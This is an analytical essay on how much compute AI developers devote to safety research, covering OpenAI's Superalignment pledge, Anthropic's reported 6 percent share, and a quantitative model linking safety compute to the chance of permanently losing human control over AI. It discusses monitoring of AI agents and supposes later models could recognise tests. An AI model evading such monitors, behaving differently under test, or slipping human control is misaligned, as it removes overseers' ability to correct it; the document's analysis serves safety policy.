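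## How much compute developers have pledged and given to safety

Few developers have said how much compute they give to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had at the time, but the team at the centre of the pledge received far less. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety had used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals.

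### What the percentage is a share of

A safety share can be a percentage of all of a developer's compute, of its research compute, or of the compute it had on a particular date. For a pledge that lasts several years, the date can matter more than the percentage because compute grows so quickly.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute when it promises 20 percent to safety for four years. Its compute triples every year, which is Kwa's estimate of the general trend, so it uses 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. Half of each year's compute goes to research. The table shows how much compute safety gets under four interpretations of the promise.

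| 20 percent of what? | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| Research compute, each year | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 400 | 10% |
| The original 100 units, each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| One year's use of the original 100 units, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |

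Safety gets 40 times as much compute in the top row as in the bottom one. In the third row, safety starts with 20 units, a fifth of the developer's compute, but by the fourth year those 20 units are only 0.7 percent of the total.

The size of the original stock can also be unclear, because the compute a company has "secured" might include chips it has ordered but not yet received. If the developer above has ordered another 200 units, counting them raises 20 percent of its secured compute from 20 units to 60.

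The share also depends on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of what a company might disclose: 64 percent of its compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, which they equate with safety, and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, which are AI systems that screen what customers ask for and what models produce. Most of the rest serves customers. This company could honestly report that safety gets 4 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute, or, if it counts the classifiers, 8 percent of all compute.

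### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale and align superintelligence step by step. This is an early version of the plan that Cotra describes, and OpenAI specified how much compute it would commit.

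The exact wording of OpenAI's pledge became important later. In its announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and promised 20 percent of its compute to "this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

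"To date" limits the pledge to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people missed this. The South China Morning Post said in its headline that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and in the article that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read to include future compute.

This misreading makes the pledge look much larger than it was. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share of a smaller total a year earlier. A fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 would therefore be a small part of what it uses now.

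### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20 percent of its July 2023 compute, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

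According to these sources, the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team of about 25 people published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

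The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five supported Leike's account and thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another thought the team had been short of compute from the start. Several believed that only Sutskever had enough influence to get compute for the team. If so, his standing in the company did more to protect the team's budget than the public promise did.

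The team also never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources did not know whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years (the third row of the table) or 5 percent each year (the fourth row). It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Two years later, The New Yorker published an 18-month investigation of Altman's public commitments. According to daily.dev's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, the Superalignment team received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. This figure is consistent with Kahn's report and more precise.

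In the example, 1 to 2 percent of all compute in the first year would be one or two units, which is well below 20 units and also below five. That amount would fit only a schedule that left most of the compute until the end.

Such a schedule is defensible, because the part of the plan that needed the most compute was running automated alignment researchers, which did not exist yet. But that does not explain why OpenAI turned down experiments the team was ready to do, or why nobody told the team when its compute would arrive.

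### What OpenAI had promised

In summer 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years. It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

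The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current models as separate. If it now counts that work towards the 20 percent, it has widened the pledge to include things it was already doing. Its reply to the senators also did not mention that 20 percent of the compute it had secured in 2023 was much less than 20 percent of its current compute.

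Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described a change of direction when Leike left. Kahn reports that they wanted to emphasise testing models in development much more than theoretical approaches to making later, more powerful models safe. Testing can take plenty of compute, so a company could increase the share of its compute that goes to safety while doing less of the research that the pledge was meant to support.

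The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms of its promise, and doing so might take only a small share of its compute. In the bottom row of the example table, the whole pledge comes to 20 units. A developer that had delivered nothing for three years could supply all 20 in the fourth with 0.7 percent of that year's compute. Outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because they would need to know how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how it interprets the four years and which work it counts.

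### A third of the research budget

In May 2024, the same month OpenAI disbanded the team, deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

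Because a budget covers staff as well as compute, a developer could meet the target of a third of its budget with less than a third of its compute, but only if it spent a much larger fraction of its payroll on safety.

A company that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, the share Anthropic reported for one week, almost certainly spends less than a third of its research budget on safety, even though the compute share understates its safety work. Epoch AI's earlier estimates, which it calls somewhat speculative, put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff. If all the staff did research, the research budget would be $7 billion, and a third of that would be $2.3 billion. Six percent of the research compute is about $250 million, so Anthropic would need to spend the other $2.1 billion on safety staff, or 72 percent of its payroll. If only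 half the payroll went to research, even assigning every researcher to safety would not bring the total to a third.

Bengio and colleagues' target of a third covers more than alignment, since "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy. That makes it easier to reach than a target of a third for only the research that matters most in crunch time.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research and development compute, and published the figure alongside its index of how much of its research Claude leads. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the estimate covers the week of 13 to 20 July. It excludes the compute used to serve customers.

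Converting this into a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and by Anthropic's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. Research therefore received a larger share than the 55 percent in Gan's starting allocation, unless other uses took a large part of the remainder.

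If two-thirds of all compute went to research, safety's 6 percent of research compute would be 4 percent of the total, or about $360 million worth over the half-year. This figure is rough because it applies the share from one week in July to spending over the previous six months.

A single week's figure can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a large training run takes a quarter of a developer's research compute and safety gets 8 percent of the rest, which is 6 percent of the total. If the developer divides the freed chips in the same way after the run, safety's share rises to 8 percent even though the developer's priorities haven't changed. Regular figures over a year would be much more informative.

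Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of how it classified its work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic did not count work as safety research if it advanced both safety and capabilities. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

If 10 percent of research compute went to mixed work, counting all of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 16 percent. Anthropic's choice seems better for a published figure, since a company that counted mixed work as safety could raise its share just by describing its projects differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else.

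There is less reason to leave out the classifiers when measuring how much a company spends on protection. Anthropic's safeguards also include systems that monitor its own AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by these agents in August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent. Other systems review what agents have already done and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine roughly the 50 most serious. Such monitoring will probably need more compute as agents do more of the research, but it doesn't produce better alignment methods, so it would help to report it separately.

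### Why compute can understate safety work

Anthropic also warns that the share of compute it gives to safety doesn't directly measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

For example, if 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much compute as a capability researcher, safety's share of research compute is 200 / (200 + 800 × 4), or about 6 percent. That is the same as Anthropic's figure, even though a fifth of the researchers work on safety. Nothing suggests that Anthropic actually has this staffing split or this difference in compute per researcher.

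This defence of a low compute share weakens as AI takes over the research. Compute figures include AI labour but not human thinking, so moving AI labour to safety also moves compute. If AI does nearly all of a developer's research, the developer could still have a low safety share because safety needs fewer large experiments, but it could no longer justify that share by citing a large human safety team.

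The most useful number for crunch time would therefore be safety's share of the compute that runs AI researchers. Anthropic published another figure, 12 percent, that might be this share, but press reports disagree about what it means. EconoTimes takes it as the share of research compute that goes to AI-driven research of all kinds, while IT之家 takes it as safety's share within AI-driven research.

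If IT之家 is right, Anthropic gave safety a larger share of its AI-driven research than of its research as a whole, as one would expect if safety research is short of labour rather than chips. At a 12 percent share, the developer with 100,000 AI researchers in the earlier example would assign 12,000 of them to safety instead of 5,000.

If EconoTimes is right, safety's share of AI-driven research could be anywhere from zero to half. Safety uses 6 percent of research compute and AI-driven work uses 12 percent, and anywhere from none to all of the safety work could be AI-driven. EconoTimes's reading seems more likely because it also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require knowing how much the agents already use.

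For now, outsiders must largely trust Anthropic's figures, because METR never made its planned check of the split. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in may eventually do so. Besides checking how Anthropic labels its projects, they would need to confirm that the company has no compute outside the records they can see (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

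Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number, since it could have made itself look better by defining safety more broadly. It also expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, which suggests it does not consider the current split ideal.

### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures by early December 2026. OpenAI already collects detailed data on its agents' work, so it could probably work out what share goes to safety.

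Some companies have committed money instead of compute. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI describes the fund as one of the largest of its kind. At $4 an hour, the cost of an agent in the experiment on ten alignment failures, the grant would pay for about 210 agents running continuously for a year. It equals 0.15 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

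The grant has some advantages over internal compute, because outside researchers can pursue ideas that a developer would not choose, and OpenAI cannot reassign them to a product launch. But as OpenAI notes, some alignment research depends on access to frontier models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often find hard to get. We cannot infer from the grant how much of that work OpenAI does internally.

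### Commitments for crunch time

Cotra observed that companies' safety plans set no figure for safety labour in crunch time, and this still seems to be true. No developer appears to have publicly committed to devoting a set fraction of its compute or AI labour to safety during that period.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge came closest to covering crunch time, since it was for an automated alignment researcher and the problem of superintelligence. But it ends in July 2027, while Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028 and Lifland's is mid-2030, so it will probably run out before crunch time begins. Even if it lasted until then, the pledged fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would be a tiny part of what the company will have.

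Recent proposals from inside the companies mostly concern how fast capabilities advance, rather than what share of compute goes to safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to this proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

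A limit like Pachocki's could raise the share of compute given to safety even if it doesn't specify a share. A developer that had reached the limit could not release the results of further capability research until its safety work caught up, so it would have reason to move chips to safety. It would also have reason to choose an easy safety test. A fixed share avoids that problem, but a developer can meet it with poor research, and it wouldn't stop capabilities from advancing if it turned out to be too small.

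A developer that wanted to commit to a share could avoid much of the confusion over OpenAI's pledge by stating what the percentage refers to and tying it to a milestone instead of a calendar date. For example, it could promise safety a quarter of its research compute from the Automated Coder until top-expert-dominating AI. Safety's compute would then grow with the company's, and the promise could not expire before it was needed. The developer would still have to admit that it had reached the Automated Coder, and it might be reluctant to if that meant giving up a quarter of its research compute.

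## A model that calculates what a larger safety share buys

Gan's model of the takeoff period gives numerical estimates of how much safer a developer would be if it committed a quarter of its compute to safety, and of what it would have to give up. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the estimates are not forecasts. The model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter, and a few of them matter far more than the rest.

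### Compute and the pace of capability

Every unit of compute in the model goes to one of three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is capability research's share of all compute, s is safety's share and i is the customers' share.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It grows at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, so xK is the compute that capability research gets.
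- ε measures how strongly the pace responds to that compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast.
- φ(F) is how productive research is when the developer's best model has capability F. Better models do better research, so φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

Suppose the developer cuts capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent. At any given date and capability, research then runs at √0.5, or about 71 percent, of its former pace. If compute stayed fixed, an 18-month takeoff would take 25.5 months. But the slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed, which offsets some of the delay.

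We can work out the actual date because reaching a given capability takes the same total research however long it takes. With ε at 0.5, the speed that compute makes possible doubles every 12 months. The research done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which comes to 1.83 at month 18. The slower developer has to accumulate the same amount at 71 percent of the rate:

0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83, so t = 22.1 months

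Halving capability research therefore delays top-expert-dominating AI by about four months.

### Safety knowledge

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Gan measures knowledge by how much it lowers risk. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard at every later date. The constant σ, about 0.086 a month, is the rate of learning when safety has 5 percent of all compute. Each month of work at that rate lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent.

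The function y(s) shows how learning responds to the safety share. Half of the learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. If the share doubles from 5 to 10 percent,

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √2 = 1.21

so learning speeds up by about a fifth. Even a developer that gave all its compute to safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast as one that gave 5 percent.

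### Hazard

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state risk, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The term k(F) is step risk, the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. A slower developer spends more months exposed to state risk but takes the same steps, so its total step risk stays the same unless it has learned more about safety by the time it takes them. Safety knowledge lowers both risks by the same proportion.

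The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Gan assumes that half of this is state risk and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper with the same scenario, Gan calculates that a developer at full speed reaches that upper half at about month 15. Most of the danger therefore comes in the last three months, and safety research has about 15 months to prepare for it.

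### Where the numbers come from

The main figures come from the AI Futures Project's proposals, where the group gives them "for the sake of example". To illustrate how a government might cap each company's risk, the group imagined outside assessors who expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The assessors think that with the cap in place, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China.

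Gan estimates how productive safety research is by choosing the value of σ, 0.086, that reproduces the drop in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan models the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its 5 percent share. Twelve months of learning add 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, because even the first model is slightly dangerous, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

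This is the weakest step in the model. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure is for a cap, not a pause. Under that cap, companies would also have reason to withdraw models they caught misbehaving, choose safer but less efficient designs and spend heavily on monitoring. Gan attributes the whole reduction to one extra year of safety research, which may make that research look more productive than the group intended.

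Gan assumed the starting shares of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, as well as the tenfold rise in research productivity.

### What a larger share buys

Suppose the developer diverts the extra safety compute from serving customers and leaves capability research at 50 percent. It then reaches each new level of capability on the original date, but knows more about safety by that point. Gan calculates the result for a 14.8 percent safety share. The rows below for 10 and 25 percent are calculated with the same equations.

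| Safety's share of all compute | Customers' share | Speed of learning | Value of services lost during takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | The same, if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 1 | none | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.21 | 6% | 65% | 20% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 1.36 | 11.5% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.62 | 25% | 46% | 12% |

Gan assumes that the value of customers' services grows with the square root of the compute behind them, so customers lose a smaller percentage of value than of compute. In the third row, they lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value. Gan treats that 11.5 percent as a budget, the most that a regulator would ask customers to give up. The largest constant safety share that fits within this budget is 14.8 percent. A developer could lower the risk further with the same budget by using more of it early.

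The last column assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed, because many people would put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan takes the lower figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave it as the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Larger safety shares reduce the cumulative hazard by the same proportion in both columns.

By these numbers, tripling the safety share is well worth doing, but if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the developer is still more likely than not to lose control. The returns also diminish. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and reduces customers' services by 6 percent. Raising it from 14.8 to 25 percent lowers the chance by 12 points and reduces services by another 14 percent.

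Slowing capability research also lowers the risk in the model. If the developer halves that research, gives the freed compute to customers and leaves safety at 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 66 percent. Moving five percentage points of compute from customers to safety instead lowers it to 65 percent. The effects are similar because both changes add similar amounts of knowledge by the end of takeoff. Slowing down adds four months of learning at the old rate, while moving compute to safety makes learning one fifth faster for 18 months.

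### Should customers or capability research pay?

The developer could also take the extra safety compute from capability research. This adds the same amount of safety work and gives more time to do it. Starting from the 14.8 percent split, moving one more percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days, and removes about 25 percent more hazard than taking that point from customers.

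The delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research uses. Gan assumes that no capability research will be left to do once top-expert-dominating AI exists, so its chips become available for other work. If customers can use all of these chips immediately, their share of compute jumps from 35 to 95 percent on the day takeoff ends, and every month of delay postpones that jump.

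The better source of safety compute therefore depends on the share of compute customers will have after takeoff. Gan calculates a threshold of 63.5 percent. Above it, delay deprives customers of so much service that taking compute from them directly removes more hazard per unit of service lost. Below it, taking compute from capability research removes more.

Customers might stay below the threshold if the freed chips suit training but not serving. Suppose they can never use more than 45 percent of all compute. The best constant split within the same budget then gives capability research 40.7 percent, safety 14.3 percent and customers 45 percent. Takeoff lasts about five weeks longer, and the chance of catastrophe is 54.8 percent instead of 57.7 percent. At this budget, raising the safety share at all lowers that chance by 17 points, compared with about three points for choosing the right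 source.

A developer also seems unlikely to stop capability research at top-expert-dominating AI, when superintelligence might be only months away. If it kept using half its compute for capability research, customers would gain no extra chips when takeoff ended, much as if the freed chips could not serve them. This is a reason to take some of the compute for a larger safety share from capability research.

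### What reverses the answer

Changes to several of Gan's assumptions can raise the threshold above 95 percent, the largest share of compute customers could have after takeoff. Capability research is then the cheaper source of compute, whatever happens to the freed chips. Changes to other assumptions can lower the threshold below 45 percent, which makes customers the cheaper source even if they can never use more compute than they started with.

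One such assumption is how much compute capability research already has. When its share is large, losing one percentage point slows it only slightly. If it starts with more than 64 percent of all compute, the compute for extra safety work should always come from capability research, and if it starts with less than 42 percent, that compute should always come from serving customers. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. That seems reasonable but not certain, because the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use of its models.

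The value of ε matters just as much. The larger safety share should come out of capability research if ε is below 0.31, and out of the share that serves customers if ε is above 0.85. Gan's value of 0.5 may be too low for crunch time. Once AI does the research, having fewer chips reduces both research labour and experiments, and the exponents for these two inputs in Redwood Research's rough formula add up to 1. Duplicated work among the AI researchers would lower that total somewhat. If ε were 1, halving capability research would delay the end of takeoff by 5.4 months instead of 4.1, and the threshold would fall to 41 percent.

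The better source of compute for safety also depends on how much customers have already lost, because each further unit they lose is more valuable to them. Once they have given up about 30 percent of the value of their services, taking compute from capability research does less damage than taking more from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. A developer that wanted a very large safety share would therefore have to slow capability research as well.

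The answer also depends on how quickly the value customers get from extra compute diminishes. If value grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, and capability research should always be worthwhile. If value grows with the 0.75 power, the threshold falls to 43 percent. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for language models that suggest the value of extra compute diminishes very quickly, though demand may respond more over several years.

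The length of takeoff has little effect on the threshold, which is about 61 percent for both a nine-month and a 36-month takeoff. This is because both sources require more resources when takeoff is longer.

Plausible values of ε and of customers' demand lie on both sides, so the model doesn't settle who should pay. It does show developers what to measure before they decide.

### When slowing capability research raises risk

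Slowing down lowers risk in the model only because the developer learns from safety research in the extra months. Suppose it learned nothing from this research and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent. Halving capability research would then leave step risk unchanged and increase total state risk by about 14 percent, since the developer would spend longer with each dangerous model. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. With Gan's baseline rate of learning, the same slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe to 66 percent.

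Learning does not have to be very fast for a slowdown to help. Gan finds that shifting compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard more than shifting it from customers, as long as safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as in the baseline. At 10 percent, shifting it from customers works better, but moving compute from capability research to safety still lowers the risk.

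The failure case applies to a developer that proceeds at a steady but slower pace. An early pause, however, can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because state risk is low at that stage and compute can keep growing during the pause. The developer then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This holds only if the danger ends when takeoff does and a fast passage is no more dangerous per step than a slow one.

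### Safety research that advances capabilities

Some safety work also makes models more capable, for example by teaching them to follow instructions better. Gan represents this spillover by counting each unit of safety compute as 0.2 units of capability research:

effective capability share = x + 0.2s

Spillover from safety research to capabilities makes little difference when capability research has half of all compute. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent increases the effective capability share from 51 to 53 percent and speeds up capability progress by about 2 percent. With a 14.5 percent safety share, spillover increases the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

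A regulator would still benefit from knowing about spillover, which brings better models to customers sooner and so makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety within the same budget than one who had to assume that safety work does nothing for customers. The extra compute could lower the chance of catastrophe by about another five percentage points.

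Spillover matters much more when capability research has little compute. Suppose safety has 25 percent of all compute, customers have 70 percent and capability research has 5 percent. Spillover from safety adds the equivalent of another 5 percent, doubling the effective capability share. The AI Futures Project assumes the same amount of spillover for this split. In Gan's equations, takeoff would last about 33 months without spillover and 28 with it. A limit on capability compute could therefore gain much less time than it appears to if safety work is allowed to advance capabilities.

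### Testing the assumptions

Gan also calculates how the results change if safety research works differently than in the baseline. The table compares a 5 percent safety share with a 14.5 percent share taken from customers. The danger of a model without any safety research is the same in every row, so the chance of catastrophe at full speed differs between rows.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe with a 5% safety share | With a 14.5% share |
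|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| It is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| It is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| The earliest knowledge loses half its value by the end of takeoff | 87% | 77% |
| Learning from dedicated compute grows with total compute | 59% | 35% |
| After takeoff, state risk continues at a quarter of its final level | 96% | 85% |
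| After takeoff, state risk continues at its full final level | 99.98% | 99.25% |

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If its productivity is a quarter of the baseline, nearly tripling the safety share lowers the risk by only about one point. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The experiments with AI agents measured how often models misbehaved on benchmarks, and nobody knows how to convert those scores into a monthly chance of losing control.

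Gan's baseline also assumes that everything learned about early models protects equally well against later ones. Some methods, such as ways of monitoring what an AI does, may carry over. Others could stop working, especially if later models can recognise tests or use a different architecture. The table's row for lost value seems closer to what a cautious developer should expect, and the larger share still lowers the risk by ten points in that row.

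Perhaps the strangest assumption is that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount. Compute grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff, so a 5 percent share provides eight times as much compute at the end as at the start, yet in the model the developer learns no faster. The assumption is defensible if alignment problems get harder about as quickly as compute grows. If instead the part of learning that uses dedicated compute grows with the square root of total compute, the model gives a much lower starting risk and a much larger benefit from increasing safety's share.

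The baseline also assumes that better models make each unit of capability compute up to ten times as productive but don't make safety research any more productive. The speedup ratio would therefore fall to a tenth of its initial value by the end of takeoff. This resembles the pessimistic case in which AI speeds up capability research long before it helps with safety. If AI helped both equally, safety research would accomplish far more than Gan's baseline implies.

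The model assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, because top-expert-dominating AI that is still under control can help align its successors. This is optimistic, because those successors could be far more capable, and the developer would have to trust AI it may not fully understand. If state risk instead continues at its full final level after takeoff, catastrophe is nearly certain with either safety share. The choice between customers and capability research hardly changes, however, because the 63.5 percent threshold rises only to about 66 percent.

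The model also includes only one developer. Its rivals are represented by a 12-month limit on delay, and they do not react to what it does. Gan studies competing developers in a separate paper, but having several developers weakens the result even without competition. Suppose three identical developers each cause a third of the cumulative hazard, and only one raises its safety share to 14.8 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 70 percent, compared with 57.7 percent if there were only one developer. The fall would be larger if that developer shared what it learned and the others used it.

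Gan invented the hazard functions h and k, but their shape has little effect on the result. With a 14.8 percent safety share, the chance of catastrophe stays between 56.7 and 59.1 percent if state risk makes up a quarter or three quarters of the hazard, or if half or 90 percent of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range. The result depends more on what the 12-month pause is assumed to achieve, and so again on how productive safety research is. The larger safety share lowers the risk to 52 percent if the pause would lower it to 30 percent instead of 40, and to 63 percent if the pause would lower it only to 50.

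### How other models treat the choice

Economists have mostly asked how much a whole society should give up for safety, rather than how one developer should divide its chips. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own lives. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI poses that risk over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

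This supports spending much more on safety, but money and compute are different constraints. A government could fund safety research generously while the developers with the best models gave that research few chips. Jones's conclusion also depends on how effective the spending is, which is about as uncertain as Gan's σ.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the speed of technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A, so the total risk is

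∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

The second factor is the time spent at each level. Faster progress shortens this time at every level, which lowers total risk if the world can eventually become safe. If it can't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If the danger comes from each new step rather than from time spent at a level, and steps are equally dangerous at any speed, faster progress doesn't change total risk.

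They then add a policy choice in which society can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. Society becomes more willing to do so as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. Risk can therefore rise and later fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

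In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, speeding up technology brings forward protective technologies along with dangerous ones, while Gan's developer can slow one kind and speed up the other. Their result is therefore not an argument against slowing capability research alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that technologies can be targeted separately. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

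For a developer, the disagreement that matters is therefore about how much safety research depends on stronger models. In Gan's baseline it doesn't depend on them, so a slower developer learns just as much about safety each month and has more months to learn. If most safety knowledge could come only from studying the next model, slowing capability research would delay that knowledge too, and much of the benefit of slowing down would disappear.

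## Whether to spend safety labour early or late in the takeoff

A developer that has decided how much compute to give safety research over the whole takeoff still has to decide when to use it. Early work can protect against every later model, but late work is done by more capable AIs that have more chips and can study models much closer to the most dangerous ones. Early work can also make late work more productive, for example by giving people better ways to check AI research. This benefit matters most if human understanding multiplies what AI labour achieves, which is one of the two possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

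### A takeoff in two halves

Suppose an 18-month takeoff consists of two nine-month halves. With no extra safety work, the cumulative hazard is 0.35 in the first half (H₁) and 1.04 in the second (H₂), which together give a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The developer can afford one short burst of extra safety research, using a fixed share of its compute. At the start of takeoff, this burst would halve the hazard in both halves. At the midpoint, the same share of compute would produce g times as much knowledge, but would protect only the second half. The total hazard is then

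early: ½ × (H₁ + H₂)

late: H₁ + H₂ × (½)^g

Spending safety labour early leaves a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If half of the knowledge gained early no longer applies to the models of the second half, the chance is 60 percent.

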